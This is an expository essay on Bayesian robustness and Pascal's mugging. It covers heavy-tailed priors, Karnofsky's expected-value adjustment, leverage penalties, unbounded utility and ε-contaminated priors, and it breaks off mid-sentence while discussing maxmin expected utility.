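*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces this line of work to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed in 1961 how the choice of distribution affects conflicts between the prior and the data. Dennis Lindley suggested heavy-tailed distributions in 1968. In 1973, Philip Dawid worked out the conditions under which the posterior ignores an outlier completely, and others adapted them to the case where it ignores the prior instead.

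As a report becomes more extreme, the agent stops relying on whichever source it had described as more prone to extremes. The posterior returns to the prior if the errors have heavier tails than the prior, and moves to the report if the prior has heavier tails than the errors.

The agent will discard the report if the error density has a tail so flat that shifting the density sideways by a fixed amount makes no difference in the limit, and if the prior falls off sufficiently faster than the errors do. For example, with t-distributed errors (5 degrees of freedom), a report of 1,000 is only about 1.2% more probable if the true value is 2 than if it is 0, so the agent learns almost nothing from it about which value is right. With bell-curve errors, a report of 10 is 66 million times more probable if the true value is 2 than if it is 0.

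O'Hagan used the term credence for the power at which a density falls in its tail, so a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a credence of 6 and a bell curve has an infinite one. A source's variance ordinarily determines its weight, but when sources seriously conflict, the side with the higher credence prevails. Credences add across independent reports that agree, so the five ordinary observations in the example have a combined credence of 30, against 6 for the outlier. Three liars who send matching reports would have the same combined credence as three honest sources, because the agent would treat their reports as independent evidence.

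If the prior and the report's errors have equally heavy tails, the posterior favours neither the prior nor an extreme report. Suppose both follow the same t-distribution, with the prior centred on 0, and the report is 20. The posterior then has equal peaks near 0 and 20, and values around 10 are about 170 times less probable than values at either peak. The posterior mean is still exactly 10, which is a poor summary because the agent thinks the report is either about right or worthless.

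An agent that acts on expected values can still be influenced by a claim it disbelieves. Suppose the prior density of the true value θ falls as 1/θ^a and the density of the error r falls as 1/r^b. For a very large report y, the probability that the report is about right scales roughly as y^(b − a). Multiplying by y gives its contribution to the expected value of θ, which scales roughly as y^(b − a + 1). As y grows, the probability goes to zero if a is larger than b, but the expected value returns to its prior level only if a is larger than b + 1. If a is between b and b + 1, the agent becomes surer that the claim is false while the expected value keeps rising.

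### When a rejected report still counts

The discussion so far has been about learning a location, such as the centre of a set of values. Andrade and O'Hagan found that an extreme report is only partly rejected when the agent wants to learn a scale, such as the typical size of losses in some line of business.

Suppose the agent thinks that the typical size is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and that losses follow a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom multiplied by that size. A source then reports one enormous loss. Such a loss is 2⁵, or 32, times as probable if the typical size is 2 as it is if the size is 1. So the agent ends up about 97% sure that the typical size is 2, whether the reported loss was a thousand or a trillion.

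In their general result, the posterior converges to the prior multiplied by θ^ρ, where θ is now the scale and ρ is one less than the credence of the errors. The limit doesn't depend on the report's exact value, but the factor θ^ρ remains because a scale multiplies the errors. Adding 2 to the centre hardly changes the height of a heavy tail far away, but doubling the scale raises it by the same factor at every distance. The report's influence therefore levels off instead of redescending, and it is weaker if the agent expects wilder errors. With a credence of 2, the factor in the example would be 2 instead of 32.

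An agent may disbelieve a report of huge stakes and still raise its estimate of how large stakes usually are because of it. O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the proofs cover fairly simple models, not the complicated ones that analysts routinely use.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Influence can also redescend without heavy tails. *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (Karnofsky, 2011) gets the same shape from two bell curves. Holden Karnofsky wrote the post for GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good a donation does, to criticise the habit of multiplying rough guesses together and acting on the resulting expected value.

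His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional. An estimate should therefore move the agent away from its prior only as far as the estimate's reliability warrants.

In his model for extreme claims, the agent's prior for the value of an action is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then claims that the action has value X. The claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, which Karnofsky represents by giving the error a standard deviation of X. With two bell curves, the posterior mean is the average of the two centres, weighted by the inverse of each variance. The prior gets weight 1 and the claim gets weight 1/X², so the posterior mean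 is

(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

In Karnofsky's model, a claimed value of 1 gives an estimated value of 0.5, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 gives about 0.001. A threat to harm one person therefore deserves more weight than a threat to harm a hundred. Someone who instead gave every claim at least a 0.01% chance of being right would value an action with claimed value X at 0.0001X or more, and would give in once X was large enough. Karnofsky argued that such a discount only looks conservative, because it stays fixed while the claim grows.

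A report's influence depends on how fast its error grows with its claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean for a claim of X would be X/2, which grows without limit. If the variance of the error grew in proportion to X, the posterior mean would be X/(X + 1), which levels off at 1. The posterior mean turns back towards zero only if the standard deviation grows faster than the square root of the claim. That is a sensible assumption for an ungrounded guess, where a bigger number usually means a bigger possible mistake, but less so for a careful measurement of something large.

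Independent confirmation weakens the effect. Four separate estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, give a posterior mean of about 0.38, compared with 0.1 for a single estimate. Karnofsky therefore advised agents to prefer conclusions with several unrelated lines of support. He also wrote that he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the framework.

### Does the result depend on the prior?

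In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, objected to one of its charts, in which the prior is 0 with a spread of 1 and the estimate is 10 with a spread of 1. The two curves barely overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong, and he thought the agent should notice its confusion instead of settling on the midpoint. Heavy-tailed models formalise much the same objection. Another commenter read the charts as illustrations of the formula, which seems right. The objection is also weaker against the mugging example, where the error is as large as the claim and the curves overlap.

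A different commenter pointed out that the value at stake in a mugger's threat does not follow a bell curve. It is almost certainly either 0, because the mugger is lying, or X, because the threat is real. The expected value is then X times the probability that the threat is real, so whether it grows with X depends on how fast that probability falls as X rises.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Steven Kaas, 2013) is the most detailed reply. MIRI, a research charity concerned with AI risk and one of those whose case the adjustment threatened, paid for it. The paper shows that the model's result comes mostly from the prior. Under a bell curve, the density ten standard deviations from the centre is e⁵⁰ times lower than at the centre, a factor of about 10²². The claim favours the value X over the value 0 by the same likelihood ratio, √e or about 1.65, however large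 X is. Larger claims therefore have less influence, because the prior density falls steeply and the evidence does not get stronger to make up for it.

Kaas asked whether anyone really holds such a prior. Suppose a coin always lands heads if the extravagant claim is true and is fair otherwise. An agent with Karnofsky's prior would need to see about 72 heads in a row before it considered a value ten standard deviations out as plausible as a value of zero. Most people would change their minds much sooner.

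Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, tested the prior against history. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones, yet a bell curve puts only about one case in hundreds of billions more than seven standard deviations above the middle. An agent with that prior would have dismissed good evidence for vaccines as a mistake, which counts against the prior.

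Karnofsky had said that the argument carries over if the bell curve describes the logarithm of the value. Kaas answered that an agent cares about the expected value, and that turning logarithms back into values gives extra weight to the upper tail. If the error in the logarithm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the claim, the posterior expectation still rises, peaks and falls. But if a claim is typically wrong by a fixed factor of about 2.7, and the prior has a spread of the same size, the expectation grows in proportion to the square root of the claim. A claim of a million times the typical value would then raise the expectation to about 1,300 times that value.

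Karnofsky replied that every model is a simplification and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and believed that it does for most reasonable priors. He also noted that many projects have looked enormously valuable in back-of-the-envelope calculations but have rarely delivered that value. Kaas thought this evidence was too weak, because if each such project had, say, a 10% chance of visible success, a handful of failures would hardly count against the estimates.

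Kaas then worked through a prior that passes Karnofsky's test. In this prior, the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars is at least 10 and follows a power law, with the probability of exceeding X falling as 1/X^1.5. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second figure is a hundred times larger but a thousand times rarer, so with equal evidence it matters about a tenth as much. Evidence ten times stronger makes up the difference, and the extra evidence needed shrinks toward zero as the tail gets closer to 1/X.

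If the prior's tail falls more slowly than 1/X, the expected value is infinite before any report arrives. Karnofsky rejected such priors because of what they imply. Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, rather than from the convenience of the decisions it leads to. This seems right about belief, but an agent with such a prior still has no usable expected value.

Kaas gave another reason not to worry about a small prior. A traveller who meets an acquaintance in a foreign country starts with odds of perhaps billions to one against its being that person, but is soon nearly certain, because seeing a familiar face can be strong enough evidence to overcome those odds. The comparison works for things that the agent can see for itself. When a report comes from a source that may be dishonest, its likelihood ratio is capped, at no more than 99 when ε = 1%.

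## Does limiting the evidence stop a claim of enormous stakes?

The cap limits how much a single report can raise a claim's probability, but the sender still chooses the claimed stake, N. The cap therefore protects an expected-value maximiser only if the claim's prior probability falls fast enough as N grows.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

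Yudkowsky was criticizing Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 1/2^k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so including that number makes a hypothesis only slightly longer and less probable. Yudkowsky worried that tiny probabilities of vast stakes would outweigh everything else in the calculations of an AI that reasoned this way.

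Philosophers mostly know Nick Bostrom's version. In his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep a promise. Pascal says one in a thousand, so the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times what is in Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep a promise of 20,000 livres than a promise of 100.

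The mugger then claims that he can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

Pascal was safe as long as he doubted larger promises more. He lost his wallet because he settled on one probability for every promise and then let the mugger choose the size of the promise. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that Bostrom's number is too small to raise the problem Yudkowsky originally posed, since he would readily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a stranger having magic powers.

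### What the cap leaves to the prior

Let π(N) be the prior probability that a stake of about size N really depends on the agent's response. A report claims that it does. With a contamination fraction of ε, the report multiplies the odds by at most (1 − ε)/ε, and the probability can't rise by a larger factor than the odds do. So

probability after the report ≤ (1 − ε)/ε × π(N)

and, multiplying by N,

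expected stake ≤ (1 − ε)/ε × N × π(N).

This bound applies to an agent that counts only the evidence an adversary cannot fake. When ε is 1%, the first factor is 99 regardless of the size of the claim, so only N × π(N) determines whether the expected stake grows with the claim.

Suppose the prior for a stake of N is π(N) = 10⁻⁶ × N^(−a), where a sets how quickly the prior falls as the stake grows. At a = 0, every stake has a prior of one in a million. At a = 1, a stake ten times larger is ten times less probable. The table gives the expected stake after one report at the full cap of 99.

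| Prior | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹² | N = 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 99 | 99 million | 99 trillion |
| a = 1/2 | 0.1 | 99 | 99,000 |
| a = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| a = 3/2 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |

At a = 1/2, an agent that hears a claim that 10¹⁸ units are at stake gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹³. The agent is nearly certain that the sender is lying, but the expected stake is still 99,000 units. If the agent loses nothing by refusing and one unit by complying, it complies with any claim above about 100 million units.

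A liar can offset the cap by claiming a larger N. In the alarm case, an agent that ignored contamination would use a ratio of 9,000, which is 91 times the ceiling. At a = 1/2, the liar makes up the difference by multiplying N by 91², or about 8,300, which adds only four digits to the claimed number. Karnofsky's bell-curve prior avoids this problem because it falls faster than any power of N.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that the mugger might just as well kill the people if the agent pays, so the two possibilities should cancel. Yudkowsky answered that they cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and nothing guarantees that they do. The cap doesn't make them match either. If "paying saves N people" and "refusing saves N people" have equal priors π(N), and the report favours the first by a ratio of L, the expected gain from paying is about (L − 1) × N × π(N). This gain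 grows with N whether L is 1.01 or 99.

The threats do cancel when L is exactly 1, which happens if the agent sets ε to one half or more. That seems about right for strangers who claim magic powers, but it doesn't help with a channel that the agent has good reason to trust most of the time.

### The leverage penalty

An argument from the economist Robin Hanson supports the case a = 1. He suggested that being in a position to decide the fate of N people is improbable, and becomes more so as N grows. As *Pascal's Mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, summarises it, only one person in N can decide the fate of N others who have no such power in return. An agent should therefore assign a prior of around 1/N to being in that position.

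Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty and loosened it slightly. If up to ten people can share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten decisions can each settle a person's fate, the prior is at most 100/N. The constant matters little because N cancels when the prior is multiplied by the stake, so the expected stake depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the claim.

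With the penalty alone, a liar who can manufacture strong evidence can still move the agent as far as that evidence goes, and with the cap alone, a liar can raise the expected stake by claiming a larger one. If the agent uses both, with the one-in-a-million prior above, a single report can't produce an expected stake of more than about 0.0001.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the leverage penalty alone does not make an agent's calculations finite. If the prior probability of saving N people is exactly 1/N, each possible N contributes one expected life, and there are infinitely many such N. He therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty from Solomonoff induction, which gives hypotheses with longer descriptions lower probability.

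### Must the agent disbelieve the sky?

Yudkowsky raised the main objection. In his story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), and the agent refuses, citing the penalty. The mugger then tears a fiery gap in the sky, which people on the next street can also see, but the agent still refuses. Raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds requires a likelihood ratio of a googolplex, and the chance that the agent's own neurons misfired and produced the sight is far greater than one in a googolplex. The agent's senses are the contaminated source here, and they again put a ceiling on the strength of the evidence.

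The refusal could also lead the agent to reject well-supported science. In the same story, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every telescope observation of dark energy. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, so the agent must reject the equations no matter how well they fit.

One of Yudkowsky's two replies is that the agent needn't believe the mugger to act. If the sight is a billion times more probable when the mugger is honest, the probability of honesty rises from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplying by the N lives at stake gives an expected billion lives saved, so the agent pays. The payment depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky found this overly clever, and felt uneasy about an agent that hands over money while thinking it will almost certainly do no good.

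Yudkowsky's other reply was that the agent should revise its prior. A well-calibrated agent should almost never meet evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 for something it had singled out in advance and rated at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it does, it should conclude that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake. Yudkowsky accepted that this departs from Bayes' rule, because a mind with limited computing power can't work out everything its assumptions imply. He insisted that only real evidence justifies the revision, so a mugger can't demand it by describing a gap in the sky. But a liar who could stage an impressive enough spectacle would still get the agent to revise its prior, and Yudkowsky called the whole problem wide open.

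The penalty is easier to overcome with evidence when the stake is the known universe. Yudkowsky put that stake at around 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the prior probability that the hundred billion humans so far would decide the universe's fate at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and he estimated that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, thought the decision rule was what needed fixing. In *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), he called the leverage penalty "a crude hack". He would refuse the stranger at first, because paying attracts more such strangers. He would pay once the stranger had opened the sky, because someone who can do that has nothing to gain by lying for five dollars. He also proposed giving no extra weight to a larger number whose only source is the person asking. An agent that can check the figures should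 still care more about 20,000 birds than 2,000.

A commenter objected that attracting muggers is an ordinary, finite cost, and that a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people outweighs it unless a penalty has already shrunk that chance. Mowshowitz answered that agents in other worlds face the same choice, so a policy of paying would have costs there as well. But he also fell back on saying that his prior probability of a genuine mugger really is that low, so his rule still seems to depend on the penalty he wanted to replace.

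### When the expected value does not exist

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) showed that some priors can leave expected utility undefined even before a mugger makes a claim. His agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment that fits what it has seen. These probabilities may shrink quickly, but they must stay above some positive computable function. He proved that a computable utility function then has well-defined expected values if and only if it is bounded.

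The proof uses B(n), the largest output of any of the first n computer programs. B(n) grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that produces one of these record outputs, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches all the agent's observations so far and then delivers at least B(n) units of utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink at a computable rate, so B(n) is large enough infinitely often to make probability times utility at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge to a finite value.

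The later *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility, so the agent cannot compare any two policies.

Capping the evidence doesn't stop a claim of enormous stakes. The theorem requires a positive computable lower bound on the probabilities. Under the cap, a report can lower the odds on any hypothesis by at most a factor of 99, and the bound divided by 99 is still positive and computable, so the theorem still applies. Yudkowsky's combined penalty avoids the theorem by cutting the probability of a stake in proportion to its size. Since the stakes outgrow every computable function, the probabilities then have no positive computable lower bound.

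According to LessWrong's entry, some readers take de Blanc to have shown that unbounded utility is always incoherent, but his result depends on the universal prior. De Blanc suggested that the simplest fix may be a bounded utility function. He also suggested considering fewer hypotheses, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, or letting utility depend on something besides the agent's perceptions.

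Finite expected values still do not guarantee a best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent with a universal prior, and requires its utility function to be continuous, roughly meaning that the distant future can change the total only slightly. In its counterexample, the agent should certainly take a particular action at some point, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

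### Doubting one's own estimate

The agent might also misjudge the probability it gives the mugger. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, explores this idea. In it, Pascal's friend Arnauld asks him to plan today for the muggers he will meet tomorrow, knowing that he will make mistakes about them.

The example starts with two equally common kinds of mugger. One kind has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whichever he guesses. Suppose the mugger makes an offer that Pascal will value at 1.5 times his wallet. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days to reach the same apparent value, so the offer is really worth over 7,500 wallets.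 At this apparent value, Pascal should therefore plan to accept offers only from the muggers he trusts least. The original offer has an apparent value of 100 wallets and is worth taking either way.

Arnauld's next model spreads the errors out in powers of ten, so Pascal's estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors do not cancel out when Pascal computes expected values. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value.

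In this model the true probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and the errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Russell reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225 and one of 10⁻¹⁰ by about 5,000, but multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500. With an estimate of 10⁻¹², Pascal would refuse a hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one.

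These figures appear to overstate the protection. Combining the prior with an estimate of 10⁻¹² gives a bell curve centred on about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 powers of ten. Because the spread is so wide, the average probability is about 1,500 times the middle value, or roughly 2.6 × 10⁻¹². On this calculation, Pascal should raise the estimate slightly and take the hundredfold offer, and he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by only about nine.

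Russell's conclusions still hold after the correction. The discount is always finite and does not depend on N, so some offer is always large enough to outweigh it. An unexpectedly low estimate is probably too low, so Pascal should scale it up. Russell thinks the discount is more useful in practice when nobody is trying to exploit the agent, as when a donor compares bed nets with a speculative project and has to guess its very small chance of success.

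### Values that come first

Some agents give certain values strict priority over others, so that any increase in the chance of gain on a higher value outweighs every gain on lower ones. For example, a person might put the salvation of a soul above any amount of money.

The cap does not protect an agent that ranks one value strictly above another. In the alarm case, the cap makes the catastrophe about a hundred times less probable after one alarm, which may well change the decision of an agent that weighs costs against benefits. An agent that ranks preventing the catastrophe strictly above money spends whatever sum is demanded, with or without the cap, because both probabilities exceed the one in a million it started with. The liar doesn't need a large N and only has to mention the higher value.

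Contrary reports can't protect the agent by reducing the probability to zero, because the cap limits them too. An agent with a prior of exactly zero is safe, but no evidence could ever persuade it. An agent is also safe if contamination is so heavy that the report carries no information. Two opposite reports of equal strength might cancel, but one more false report would undo that.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes the same result for infinite payoffs under expected value, where any positive probability of an infinite payoff takes precedence over every finite consideration. The problem arises even without liars, because nearly every action slightly changes the chance of a higher-ranked gain. Under a strict ordering, lower-ranked values would therefore hardly ever decide anything.

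### Bounding the value

The cap limits the probability, and an agent could complete the protection by also limiting the value. Suppose it values no outcome above 10 billion units. At a = 1/2, the expected stake then rises to about 10 when N reaches 10 billion and falls for larger claims, because the prior keeps shrinking while the value stays fixed. At a = 0, the expected stake levels off at 990,000, so the agent would need a much lower bound. One commenter on Yudkowsky's original post gave the general rule that an agent that thinks it silly to stake everything on a 1 in X chance must value its best outcome at less than X times its worst.

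The usual objection is that the only justification for the bound is the trouble it prevents. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on protecting AI systems from such offers, Razdan adds that valuing each further unit of something isn't obviously irrational, and that a reward such as a longer life might raise the bound itself. Another objection is that an agent that stops counting at 10 billion lives is indifferent between saving 10 billion people and saving 20 billion. Mowshowitz argued that even if each person's concerns have a tight bound, those of a very large group may have no effective bound.

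### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another agent might treat every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and a = 1/2, the agent ignores any claim above about a trillion. The liar does best by claiming slightly less than that, which gives an expected stake of about 98. At a = 0, the probability stays near one in ten thousand for every N, so the same threshold rules out no claims.

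Raising the threshold enough to help at a = 0 would make the agent ignore risks it should take seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. The threshold therefore has to be far below one in a million, which leaves the agent exposed to any claim whose probability it puts somewhat above the threshold.

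Razdan recounts that the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected a fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities because many of them can add up to a large one. In a lottery with a billion tickets, an agent with a threshold of one in a million would ignore every possible winner. Nicholas Smith answered that the threshold can vary between decisions and must never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome.

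Razdan proposes setting the threshold at the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ for a well-built machine. He argues that no evidence could make the agent think a less probable hypothesis more likely than such a failure, since the failure would explain the same evidence. This seems right about what the agent can believe, but less so about what it should do. If the agent's reasoning has failed, it may have no reason to prefer paying to refusing. The less probable hypothesis can then still determine its choice, because only that hypothesis gives it a reason to choose one over the other.

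### Permission to refuse

Tarsney replaces expected value with stochastic dominance as the general rule. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for some level. Tarsney holds that choosing a dominated option is irrational. On its own, this principle settles few choices, since even a very good bet doesn't dominate refusing if the agent might lose.

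An agent is uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from its own choice. With enough of this background uncertainty, options with a higher expected value often come to dominate, so the agent has to take good ordinary bets. Dominance is harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff.

Suppose paying costs one unit and the background value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 billion units. Refusing leaves the total one unit higher. The chance that this unit lifts the total past a given level is highest, at about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, for a level in the middle of the curve. However large N is, paying can raise the chance of passing that level by at most the probability that the claim is true. If that probability is below 4 × 10⁻¹¹, paying doesn't dominate and the agent may refuse. With the cap at 99 and a = 1/2, this holds for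 every claim above about six trillion.

The obvious objection is that the amount of value in distant places, which the agent can't affect, seems irrelevant to whether it should hand over a wallet. Tarsney concedes that its relevance is implausible at first, but defends it at length. His rule permits refusal but doesn't require it, so an agent that follows the rule and pays the mugger has not acted irrationally.

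## What changes if the doubt is placed on the agent's own prior?

In the alarm case, the agent doubted its sources but took the one-in-a-million prior as correct. One alarm leaves the probability of catastrophe at 0.009% in large part because of that prior, and the agent may have little evidence for it. A prior estimated from a rough model or a short historical record could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The agent can allow for this by moving ε from the reports to the prior, and the same 1% then shifts its conclusions in the other direction.

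### A class of priors

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In the version that matches Huber's model, the agent replaces its single prior with every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq

π0 is the base prior, the agent's best statement of its beliefs, and q is any distribution over the possible states of the world. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in π0 that the agent considers possible. The formula is Huber's mixture again, but no adversary writes q, and ε is not a frequency.

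In the alarm case, the prior is 0.99 in a million if q puts all its weight on "no catastrophe", and just over 1% if q puts it all on "catastrophe". So a 1% allowance can reduce the probability of catastrophe by only a hundredth of its value, but can multiply it by ten thousand. The effect is similarly lopsided for any rare event.

### The lowest and highest posterior

Each prior in the class leads to its own posterior, and the agent wants the two extremes. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the class as all mixtures of the priors that put all of ε on a single state. The agent needs to check only those single-state priors, because the posterior moves in one direction between any two priors.

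Huber published the resulting formulas in 1973, and Berger and Berliner also studied the range for narrower classes. For a claim and a report,

lowest = (1 − ε)a / [(1 − ε)(a + b) + εh0]

highest = [(1 − ε)a + εh1] / [(1 − ε)(a + b) + εh1]

Here a is the probability, under the base prior, that the claim is true and the report arrives, and b is the probability that the claim is false and the report arrives. Without contamination, the posterior is a/(a + b). The term h1 is the highest probability of the report in any state where the claim is true, and h0 is the highest in any state where it is false. The posterior is lowest when all of ε goes to the state that gives h0, and highest when it all goes to the state that gives h1.

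After one alarm, a is 9 × 10⁻⁷, b is about 10⁻⁴, h1 is 0.9 and h0 is 0.0001. The posterior ranges from about 0.9% to about 98.9%. At the upper end, εh1 is 0.009, about ninety times the sum of the other terms in the denominator.

Under the most alarming prior, the catastrophe is real on about 10 million out of a billion occasions, and there are about 9 million true alarms and 99,000 false ones. When the 1% contamination was on the reports instead, it produced 10 million false alarms.

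| Where the 1% goes | No report | One alarm | Two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.0001% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| On the reports | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.8% |
| On the prior | 0.0001% to 1% | 0.9% to 98.9% | 98.8% to 99.9999% |

An agent that doubts its prior is nearly certain after two alarms, whereas one that doubts its reports needs four. This is because doubt about the prior is counted once, however many reports arrive, while doubt about reports is counted again with each one.

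The single alarm multiplies the odds at both ends of the agent's range by 9,000, so the top stays about 10,000 times the bottom. The agent may seem far less certain because the range grows from 1 percentage point to 98, but this happens because the new odds lie where a factor of 10,000 covers almost the whole probability scale.

An agent can also doubt both its prior and the reports. If it places 1% doubt on the prior and counts only the evidence that an adversary cannot fake, its posterior probability after one alarm ranges from 0.009% to about 47%. The upper bound stays just below one half because the highest prior odds are about ε/(1 − ε) and a report's likelihood ratio is at most (1 − ε)/ε, so their product is about 1.

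### Letting the report choose the prior

Berger and Berliner gave more attention to another use of the class, in which the agent uses the data to pick one prior from it. They recommend the prior that gives the highest probability to the report that arrived, and call it the type II maximum likelihood prior. The method works like ordinary maximum likelihood, but picks a prior instead of a state of the world.

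If q can be any distribution, the best choice puts all its weight on the state that best explains the report. After an alarm, that state is the catastrophe, so the agent's probability of catastrophe ends up at 98.9%, the top of the range. After silence, that state is "no catastrophe", and the probability ends up at about one in ten million.

The method is easier to see with reports that have a size. Suppose the base prior for some value is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the report's error has the same spread, and ε is 1%. The posterior is then a weighted average of the ordinary posterior, centred on half the report, and a spike at exactly the reported value. The weight on the spike is

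εf / [(1 − ε)m + εf]

where f is the probability density of the report if the reported value is exactly right, and m is its density under the base prior. As the report moves away from 0, m shrinks and f stays the same, so the weight moves to the spike.

| Report | Weight on the reported value | Estimate | Estimate without contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.04 | 1 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.88 | 2 |
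| 6 | 99% | 5.97 | 3 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 10.00 | 5 |

An agent that puts the 1% doubt on its own prior believes a report more completely the more extreme it is. An agent that puts the 1% on the reports instead discounts extreme reports more heavily. If it supposes that one report in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 100, its estimate after a report of 10 is about 0.001. As in Dawid's result about conflicting sources, the agent gives up whichever source it had described as prone to extremes.

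The method was meant to make the agent believe the data in this way. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* quotes Huber's view that robustness "should prevent an uncertain prior from overwhelming the observational evidence". A scientist with careful measurements and a vague prior should want that protection. But it also helps a liar, because it removes the influence of the prior, which was the agent's only defense against the lie.

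Limiting q to symmetric distributions with a single peak, which Berger and Berliner also considered, helps a little. In the example, q must then spread evenly on both sides of 0 to reach the report, so most of its weight falls away from the report. At a report of 4, the contaminating part of the prior gets a weight of 14% instead of 44%, and the estimate is 2.26. But at a report of 10, the agent still concludes that the value is about 9.9. *Restricted Type II Maximum Likelihood Priors on Regression Coefficients* (Peña and Berger, 2020) adds restrictions for a different task, choosing the spread of priors in regression.

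Moreno, Martinez and Cano study a stronger restriction, under which q must reproduce any probabilities that the agent is confident of. If the agent in the alarm case is confident of the one-in-a-million probability, no contamination can change it and the range shrinks to a single number. The method therefore doesn't protect an agent that is wrongly confident in its figure for the rare event.

### Acting on the worst case

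A range of probabilities is not enough to determine a decision. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) propose a decision rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* and motivate it with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They usually don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with known proportions. No single probability fits these choices, because black and red in the unknown urn would both have to be less likely than one half.

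Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person holds a set of priors and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. They prove that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they followed this rule. Most of the axioms are standard, but two carry the argument:

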